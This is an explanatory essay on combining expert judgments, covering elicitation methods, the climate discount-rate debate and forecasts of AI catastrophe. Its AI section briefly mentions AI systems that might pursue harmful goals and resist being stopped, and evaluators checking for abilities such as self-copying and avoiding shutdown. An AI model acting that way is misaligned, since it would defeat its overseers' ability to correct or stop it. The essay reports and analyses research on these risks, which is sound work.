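The main alternatives differ in whether experts respond to one another and in who produces the final answer. In *Delphi*, an older method, experts answer in rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of everyone's answers, according to *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*. In the *Sheffield method*, a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution. The *IDEA protocol* also includes a group discussion, but the experts then answer again in private.

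| Method | After the first private answers | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Model | Experts do not see one another's answers | Average weighted by test results |
| Delphi | Experts see a summary and answer again | Average of the last round |
| Sheffield method | The group discusses its differences | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| IDEA protocol | The group discusses, then each expert answers again | Average with equal weights or weights from a test |

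Discussion matters most when experts have different evidence. In the urn example, where two people each saw a white ball and answered 10%, the Classical Model would give 10% however it weighted them. If the two talked, they would combine their evidence and correct the answer. But discussion can let a forceful person sway the group. The Montserrat scientists tried to get the benefits of discussion while limiting this risk by debating a question first and then answering individually.

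Goossens and Cooke criticise early Delphi studies for asking only for best estimates, which do not show how uncertain the experts are. A Sheffield group produces a full distribution, but analysts cannot re-create the group's agreement from part of the test, as they can a result calculated by formula. In one small trial, a Sheffield group of three did better than any of its members had at first. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which of the Classical Model, the Sheffield method and IDEA works best.

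### Morgan's case against combining

All these methods are designed to produce a single answer, which Morgan opposes when experts hold very different models of the world. According to Hanea and colleagues, Morgan's position is that decision-makers should instead see a separate estimate for each school of thought.

The Montserrat scientists faced this kind of uncertainty because they did not know whether hotter magma was still rising into the chamber beneath the volcano or had stopped rising long before. The answer affected how long the eruption might last and how large it could become. Suppose half a panel thinks the magma is still rising and expects 20 more years of eruptions, while the other half expects two. The average is 11 years, which neither group expects. A government that built housing to last 11 years would probably have planned badly whichever group was right.

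Reporting the estimates separately would show officials that the dispute is about the magma, so they could pay for research on it. They could also work out the best policy under each model. If the same policy is best under both, they don't need to combine the models. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests analysing the effects of divergent expert judgments separately.

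If the models support different policies, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one. The Classical Model sets the weights by a published rule, whereas an official using a portfolio may set them without telling anyone or even noticing. Test questions may not help much in setting the weights, because two models that fit the volcano's past equally well can get the same score. A reasonable compromise is to publish each model's results beside the combined distribution, and to show that whole distribution instead of only its average. In the magma example, readers would then see one peak at two years and another at 20.

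### Events unlike any test question

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the target questions. This is plausible when the two sets of questions are similar. For instance, scientists can measure how much a toxic cloud spreads over one kilometre and use this to test experts who must predict its spread over 50 kilometres. But Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict how well experts judge matters in their own field.

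There may be no suitable way to test how well experts can forecast an unprecedented event. The Montserrat scientists had to consider an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far in the eruption. They knew of nothing on that scale in the island's past, but they would not call it impossible. An expert who knew what share of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide might not be good at estimating the chance of such an explosion. The explosion would also be a one-off event that either happens or does not, and Hanea and colleagues note that a range around the probability of such an event has no clear meaning that observation could check.

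Asking more experts would not solve this problem. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. The same difficulty affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, which nobody can score in time to use the results. Cooke and Goossens themselves accept this limit. They advise analysts who cannot find relevant test questions to give up on performance-based weights and either survey the range of expert opinion or give the different interest groups equal representation.

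## The discount rate for climate damage

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains the idea with a loan. At 3% interest, someone who borrows £100 today repays £103 in a year, so £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. To choose a rate, economists need both a forecast and a judgment about how much weight people should give to their descendants. Test questions can show how well an expert forecasts, but not what that weight should be.

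Climate policy mostly costs money now to prevent damage much later. The choice of discount rate hardly matters over one year, but it can decide a policy over a century. In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate to use for climate change. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the answers ran from −3% to 27%. Weitzman had not asked for reasons, so someone who answered 6% might have expected fast economic growth or cared little about the distant future.

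### The Ramsey rule

A formula that the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey published in 1928 separates these reasons:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate and g is the forecast growth in consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ, measures impatience, or how much less a given amount of wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future. The term η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people grow richer.

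The formula assumes that an extra pound is worth c^(−η) to someone who already consumes c. If η is 1, the pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra pound therefore falls by about η × g a year, and impatience lowers it by another δ.

Growth is a factual matter. Many economists treat δ and η as ethical choices, but others try to read them from markets.

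### Stern and Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, called in 2006 for strong and early cuts in emissions. He discounted future welfare at a rate (δ) of 0.1% a year, only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose DICE model compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change, favoured starting with smaller cuts. He attributed Stern's conclusion to "an extreme assumption about discounting".

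| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of 100 units of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 24.9 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.47 |

At Stern's discount rate, it is worth spending up to 24.9 units now to prevent the damage, about 53 times as much as at Nordhaus's rate. Stern and Nordhaus could agree on every detail of the damage and still reach these figures.

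Growth slows over time in Nordhaus's model, so his discount rate falls. Drupp and colleagues put his long-term rate at 4.5%. The same δ and η give that rate if growth is 1.5%. At that rate, the damage would be worth 1.2 units today, still only a twentieth of Stern's figure.

### How much of the gap is factual

The two rates in the table differ by 4.1 percentage points. The substitution test should show how much of this gap comes from the growth forecasts. If Stern adopts Nordhaus's forecast, his rate rises to 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.1%, so the forecast accounts for 0.7 points, or 17% of the gap. If Nordhaus adopts Stern's, his rate falls to 1.5 + 2 × 1.3 = 4.1%, so the forecast accounts for 1.4 points, or 34%.

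Both calculations are right. The rule multiplies growth by η, and Nordhaus's η is twice Stern's, so a change in the forecast moves his rate twice as far. Starting from Stern's figures, the whole gap consists of:

- 1.4 points from the difference in δ
- 1.3 points from the difference in η
- 0.7 points from the difference in growth
- 0.7 points that appear only because η and growth both differ

The last item comes from the factual and value disagreements together. An analyst could divide it equally between them and report that growth explains 26% of the gap, but the equal split would only be a convention.

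The share of the gap that closes also depends on what the analyst measures. For the present value of the damage, using Nordhaus's forecast lowers Stern's figure from 24.9 to 12.5 and closes 51% of the gap, while using Stern's forecast raises Nordhaus's figure from 0.47 to 1.8 and closes only 5%.

The answer is clearer for a particular decision. Suppose a project would prevent the damage at a cost of 10 units today. Stern would approve it under either growth forecast and Nordhaus would reject it under either, so their difference in values is enough to make them disagree. The same is true for any cost between 1.8 and 12.5 units. At a cost of 15, Stern would reject the project if he accepted Nordhaus's forecast, and at a cost of 1, Nordhaus would approve it if he accepted Stern's. An impartial board could therefore identify which projects the two would still dispute after agreeing about growth,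 even though it could not say what share of the climate dispute is factual.

### Asking experts for the parts

Drupp and colleagues identified 627 experts who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. In 2014 they asked these experts to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than 100 years. They requested a separate figure for each part of the Ramsey rule, then the discount rate each expert would recommend for risk-adjusted benefits and the range each would be comfortable recommending. In all, 185 experts gave numerical answers.

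| | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person, g | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% | 5% |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 8% |
| Value lost as income grows, η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% | 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% | 10% |

The most common δ was zero, and 38% of the experts gave 0.1% or less, much as Stern had. But the factual disagreement was also large. In a rough calculation around the mean answers, changing g by one standard deviation moves the Ramsey rate by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for δ and 1.4 for η.

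The experts agreed more on which rates were acceptable than on which to recommend. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the experts considered 2% acceptable. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and Nordhaus's long-term 4.5% to 31%. Some rate between 1% and 3% was acceptable to 92%, but not necessarily the same one. An expert who would go no higher than 1% and one who would go no lower than 3% both count towards the 92%, yet the first would value our 100 units of damage at 37 or more and the second at 5.2 or less.

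The Ramsey rule turned out to be a poor description of how most of these experts think. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own δ, η and g into the formula, the result averaged 3.5%, more than a point above the average recommendation. It matched the expert's recommendation in only 36 cases. Some experts had gone lower because future growth is uncertain, which is a reason to save more in case it disappoints. An extended rule allows for this by subtracting

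½ × η × (η + 1) × σ²,

where σ is the volatility of growth. With η at 2 and σ at 3.6%, a standard estimate, this lowers the rate by only 0.4 points. Among the experts who recommended less than the simple rule implied, σ would have to average 11% to explain the difference, so many of them must have had other reasons as well. Some mentioned the growing scarcity of natural goods. Others went above the rule because public money could earn more elsewhere. Putting a new growth forecast into the formula therefore does not reliably predict what a given expert would recommend.

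Whether experts disagree about facts or values also affects how to combine their answers, a point that Drupp and colleagues credit to a 2015 paper by Freeman and Groom. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 5%. If both are forecasting the same interest rate and their errors are likely to cancel out, it is sensible to use the average, 3%, which values the damage at 5.2 units. If they differ over ethics, there are no errors to cancel, and an official might instead average what each thinks the damage is worth. That gives 18.9 units, as if the rate were 1.7%. Someone who has only the two rates cannot tell which method is appropriate.

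### The same rate for different reasons

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later put the same questions to philosophers. They identified 46 with relevant publications and heard from 29, but only 15 gave any numbers. The philosophers' mean recommended rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists'. Ten of the 11 who gave a range would accept 2%.

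The two groups' reasons differed. The philosophers' median δ was 0.075%, compared with 0.5% for the economists, because more philosophers thought that people's welfare should count equally whenever they are born. The philosophers' median η was 1.25, compared with 1 for the economists, although with so few answers this difference could be chance. A lower δ reduces the discount rate, while a higher η raises it. When Nesje and colleagues ran an updated version of DICE with each pair of medians, the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'.

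In the Ramsey rule, the two pairs of medians give the same rate, 2.2%, when growth is 1.7%, which happens to be the economists' mean forecast. If growth stopped, the philosophers' values would give 0.075% and the economists' 0.5%. The 100 units of damage would then be worth 93 units today to the philosophers and 61 to the economists. Hammond would have called the agreement on 2.2% false, as with two Denver officials who rank the bullets alike for different reasons. If everyone accepted a lower growth forecast, the two groups' differences in values, which cancel out at 1.7% growth, would lead to a dispute about the rate.

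### Ethical choices or market facts

Stern chose δ and η mainly on ethical grounds. Nordhaus chose his so that the model's discount rate would match the returns people earn on investments. They disagreed about both the numbers and whether δ and η are value judgments.

The best argument for basing the discount rate on market returns applies even if our descendants' welfare counts as much as ours. One unit invested at 5.5% a year grows to about 211 units in a century. If a climate project costs one unit and prevents only 100 units of damage, our descendants would be better off with the investment. This assumes that someone makes the investment and leaves it alone for 100 years, and that the return holds up in a damaged climate.

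There is also more than one market rate. According to Drupp and colleagues, the average real return worldwide between 1900 and 2016 was 1.8% on government bonds and 0.8% on short-term government bills. An economist who used bills as the guide would get a lower rate than Stern's. Bills mature too soon to match climate damage well, but returns on company shares include a reward for risk, so they are not an obvious match either. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure than they had supposed about which interest rate to use instead. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, complained that many analyses overlook the problems with market information and pay too little attention to how large the damage could be.

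Even if the market revealed exactly how impatient people are, that would be a fact about people alive today. Whether their impatience should determine what they leave to people who cannot yet trade or vote is a question of values, so the market approach does not avoid ethics.

An ethical approach does not have to produce a low δ either. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Stern for ignoring a tradition dating back to David Hume in which people may give more weight to those closer to them. They thought this tradition also better matched what the public believes. Stern objected to pure time preference partly because of irreversible harm. UK government guidance records his review's conclusion that such preference is not ethically defensible where a policy causes large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to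 the present. One philosopher in the 2023 survey would similarly have varied η, using zero for wrongful harms such as climate change and 1.5 for everything else.

The result of the substitution test depends on where an economist draws the line between facts and values. An economist who sets δ and η to match a market return of 5.5% has to adjust δ or η after accepting Stern's growth forecast of 1.3%. If η stays at 2, δ rises to 2.9% and the discount rate stays at 5.5%. The growth forecast then explains none of the gap, instead of 17% or 34%.

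About 80% of economists in the 2014 survey wanted the discount rate to reflect both justice towards future generations and forecasts of market returns, and the median weight on justice was 70%. An expert who relied entirely on markets would typically recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on ethics. One philosopher refused to assign weights, arguing that ethics and facts have no separate shares because nobody can work out what justice requires without first knowing the facts. An impartial board could publish the rates that each approach gives, but it would be taking a side if it made one approach the official method.

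### Government rates in 2026

The United States has recently changed its official discount rates twice. Under the 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, agencies used 3% to reflect people's choices about consumption and 7% to reflect returns on investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%. The rate fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, and the government planned to update the 2% every three years as the economy changed. *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that agencies were to account for lost private investment through a "shadow price of capital", which counts the loss as a cost of the project, so analysts no longer need a higher discount rate to represent it.

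In Executive Order 14192, quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, President Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB rescinded the newer version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That April, its director replaced a companion circular on federal programmes with its 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The government uses a 7% rate when it adds up the costs and savings of regulations under the order, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. In March, OMB (2026) issued rates for this year, but only for narrower work such as deciding whether to lease or buy.

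At a discount rate of 2%, 100 units of damage a century from now are worth 13.8 units today. At 3% they are worth 5.2, and at 7% they are worth 0.12. An agency that moves from the 2023 rate of 2% to 7% values the same damage at less than a hundredth of what it did before, without changing any climate forecast.

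## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could pursue harmful goals and resist attempts to stop them, or that someone could use AI to make a weapon that kills almost everyone. Economists who forecast growth to set a discount rate can at least study past growth, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, so forecasters have to rely on theoretical arguments, loose analogies and early signs of danger.

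### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, disease or threats to humanity in general. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. The teams also wrote up their main arguments. The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for persuading others.

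The table combines the AI figures with the wider medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Extinction included any fall in the world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
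| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

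The medians may not represent AI experts in general. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The gap may be partly because the experts expected powerful AI sooner. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once such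 AI existed.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities hardly mattered for at least one decision. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. By the substitution test, a superforecaster who adopted the experts' probabilities would have had little reason to rank AI differently.

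### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

A forecaster's pay can also depend on the squared-difference score that Aspinall and Wadge used on Montserrat, but only once the outcome is known. A forecast for 2100 takes too long to judge, and nobody could be paid if humans went extinct.

The missing reward also distorts the forecast. Suppose Kate thinks a catastrophe has probability p, and will receive 1 − (q − outcome)² for a forecast of q, where the outcome is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if not. Let v be what money would be worth to her after the catastrophe, compared with its worth otherwise. Her expected reward is then

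p × v × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²),

and the forecast that makes it as large as possible is

q = pv ÷ (pv + 1 − p).

If money is worth the same whether or not the catastrophe happens, v is 1 and her best forecast is p, the probability she actually believes. If money is worthless after the catastrophe, v is 0 and her best forecast is 0, whatever she believes.

If a catastrophe would make money less valuable but not worthless, a paid forecast cannot separate belief from value. Suppose Kate believes the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but money would be worth only a tenth as much to her afterwards. She does best by forecasting 2.4%. Someone who believes the chance is 2.4% and would value the money equally either way should give the same answer. Mongin's observer had this problem when the same outcome could have different values in different states. Hanson's betting markets would have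 it too, because nobody gains by holding an asset that pays out only after everyone has died.

### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about the years after 2030, the tournament's organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person more the closer their prediction is to the other group's median forecast. The payment arrives within days, and its value does not depend on whether the catastrophe happens. If the other group is careful and honest, a forecaster's best guess at its median should be her own best estimate of the truth, because evidence that persuades her should also persuade them.

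When forecasters are rewarded for matching one another, their answers depend on what they expect the others to do. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. A lazy forecaster would say zero, a quick search would suggest 100 million, and serious modelling would give 500 million. All three could win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

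Private information is another weakness. Someone who has read an important article the others have missed will do better by ignoring it. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will.

In a randomised experiment, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring works on questions with enough information to lead careful people to similar answers, but much weaker evidence that it works on human extinction from AI, where months of discussion had not produced similar answers.

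In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks of extinction. This might be a reason to trust the lower figures, but the same pattern could have appeared if the higher figures were right. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Anyone who assumes others share their view will score badly if that view is far from the median, whether or not it is correct. The superforecasters were also better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

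### Percentages and odds

The organisers also asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same group, they gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

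Someone who answers 5% may mean only that extinction is possible but unlikely, because people rarely use percentages below one. The examples in the follow-up could have lowered answers by making tiny numbers seem normal. The organisers changed the format and the examples together, so the result does not show how much each mattered or which answer was closer to what people believed. Many respondents may have had no definite probability in mind.

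Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but the organisers did not run this comparison on them. They did give tournament participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk to read, four of which were 5%. Morgan's committee had shown that people can use the same word for very different probabilities, and the survey showed that asking for a number in two different ways can also produce very different answers. An impartial body would therefore have to standardise the form of its questions as well as their content.

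### How the near-term forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's questions had answers within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI progress. Three were about scores on standard tests of AI systems, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

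| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The four results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but rapid progress on one test makes rapid progress on the others likely, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

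The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk, so these results are little help in choosing between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

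The AI results provide evidence about how soon powerful systems will exist, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe, but little evidence about whether such systems would kill everyone. A superforecaster who now expects faster progress could still believe, as the median superforecaster did in the later survey, that the risk would be about 1% even if AI could replace human labour by 2070.

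### A search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

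The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, online and in video calls. Over that time, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had not changed their forecasts because of the arguments they heard.

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views of the larger risk. Most would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close the gap between the groups by only about 5%.

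An invented example shows how little a good question can narrow a disagreement. Kate is concerned about catastrophe from AI, and Liam is sceptical. Each has thought about how a finding by evaluators would change their estimate of the risk.

| | Kate | Liam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |
| Risk if they find them | 22% | 1% | 21 points |
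| Risk if they do not | 18% | 0.02% | 18 points |

On average, Kate and Liam give a 30% chance that the evaluators will find the abilities. At that probability, the expected gap between their estimates once the answer is known is 18.9 points, one point (5%) less than now. If the evaluators found the abilities, the gap would widen by about a point, because Kate's estimate would rise more than Liam's.

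Measured as a ratio, though, the same finding would bring their estimates much closer. Kate's estimate is now about 170 times Liam's, and after the finding it would be 22 times. For policy, the size of the gap matters less than whether anyone's estimate crosses the threshold for a precaution. If Kate and Liam both thought a safety rule was justified at any risk above 0.5%, the finding would raise Liam's estimate past that threshold and end their dispute over the rule. A crux that closes 5% of the gap could therefore settle disputes over some policies but not others.

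The two groups also tended to have different cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The sceptics would learn most from evidence of new lethal technologies or of real AI systems seeking power. Research on one group's main uncertainty would often not change the other group's views.

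### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to participants failing to engage with one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the years before 2030 also explained little of the disagreement, as the weak cruxes suggest.

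Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

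The two sides' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. Whether this counts as near agreement depends partly on values. Someone who cares about people equally whenever they live might find the two forecasts almost equally alarming. But someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year would give a harm in 2450 less than 2% of the weight of the same harm today, and would find the sceptics' forecast much less worrying.

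The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what humans have done to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These are differences in how to judge evidence, so they count as factual disagreements, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle them before 2100.

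None of the four explanations was that one side cared less about human survival. But the participants forecast outcomes and did not choose policies, so the project was unlikely to find such a difference. Two people who agreed on a 1% risk could still disagree about whether to slow down AI research that might cure diseases. Values might also have affected the forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility of motivated reasoning, and found that a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

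### What public arguments disagree about

Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests often leave their values unstated. They also used the labelled premises to find where opposing speakers differ. The interviews come from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

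The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a difference a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had resolved all the others. The September 2026 version of the paper gives these average shares for three debates:

| What the speakers differed over | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
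| Causes and effects | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The first three rows are factual disagreements of the same kind as Ana and Ben's. They make up about 85% of the root differences over extinction and 93% of those over jobs, but only 60% in the debate about whether AI companions are good for people. Most of the remainder concerns definitions. The paper gives the 33% for that last debate as a share of all differences, not only root differences.

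The paper's comparison of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical of the extinction debate. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself. In the relationships debate, Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, offers evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute this evidence but questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the kind of good people should want.

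Many apparent opponents did not contradict each other. The models found incompatible conclusions in 82% of the pairs on extinction, but in only 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on relationships. If one guest says that AI companions help lonely people and another says that human company is better, both can be right.

One objection is that unstated values make a conflict of values look smaller than it is. Koçak and colleagues reply that their analysis includes the premises the software inferred, and that the adversarial collaboration also traced the extinction dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes, even though its participants had months to bring up their values.

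Neither reply fully answers the objection. A language model filling a gap in an argument is likely to supply a widely shared value, such as that extinction is bad, which would make two speakers' values look more alike than they are. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but a reviewer would find it hard to fault a plausible guess about someone's values. The collaboration, like most of the podcast conversations, was mainly about what AI will do, whereas people arguing over a specific law would have to say what they would give up for safety.

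The percentages also give every difference equal weight. Suppose two speakers disagree about nine facts that would not change which policy either one favors, and about one value that would. Their dispute would be counted as 90% factual, even though the substitution test would show that it was entirely about values.

### Severity and responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 that asked 272 experts about the size of the risks and who should deal with them. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations carried on as usual and one in which they adopted practical safety measures.

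With business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design. With the safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%.

These figures are higher than the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, which was a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies defined catastrophe differently. The tournament's question required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study required more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cause a loss of that size without killing anyone, so an expert could consistently give both answers.

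The scale caused a similar problem within the study. A harm could also count as catastrophic if it did lasting damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally bad. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equally severe is a value judgment, and it was part of the scale before any expert gave a probability.

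When the experts disagreed about severity, they differed mainly over the probability of extreme outcomes. Their disagreement about responsibility was largely over who ought to act, which is a question of values. The study's definition of responsibility included both factual and value questions, since it covered who can reduce a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. On average, the experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, and thought users and the public most vulnerable. Someone who accepted all of that could still think that users should bear more of the burden because they choose to use the product, and better forecasts of severity would not resolve that disagreement.

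### The case against using the probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on any of these estimates of the probability of extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good record. Insurers can use data on past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the frequency and effects of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and from physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither similar events nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as guesses.

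They also doubt that a good forecasting record could help. One forecaster might always know the true probability of an event, while another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of ordinary events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better using one common score, and about a trillion using another. Someone could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent record.

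Those numbers are so large because most of the events are not rare, and the two forecasters agree on those. Exaggeration is easier to detect with a set of rare events. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and the forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. The more serious difficulty is finding 300 events that resemble human extinction from AI closely enough for the result to be relevant. Cooke's weights likewise fail when there are no suitable test questions.

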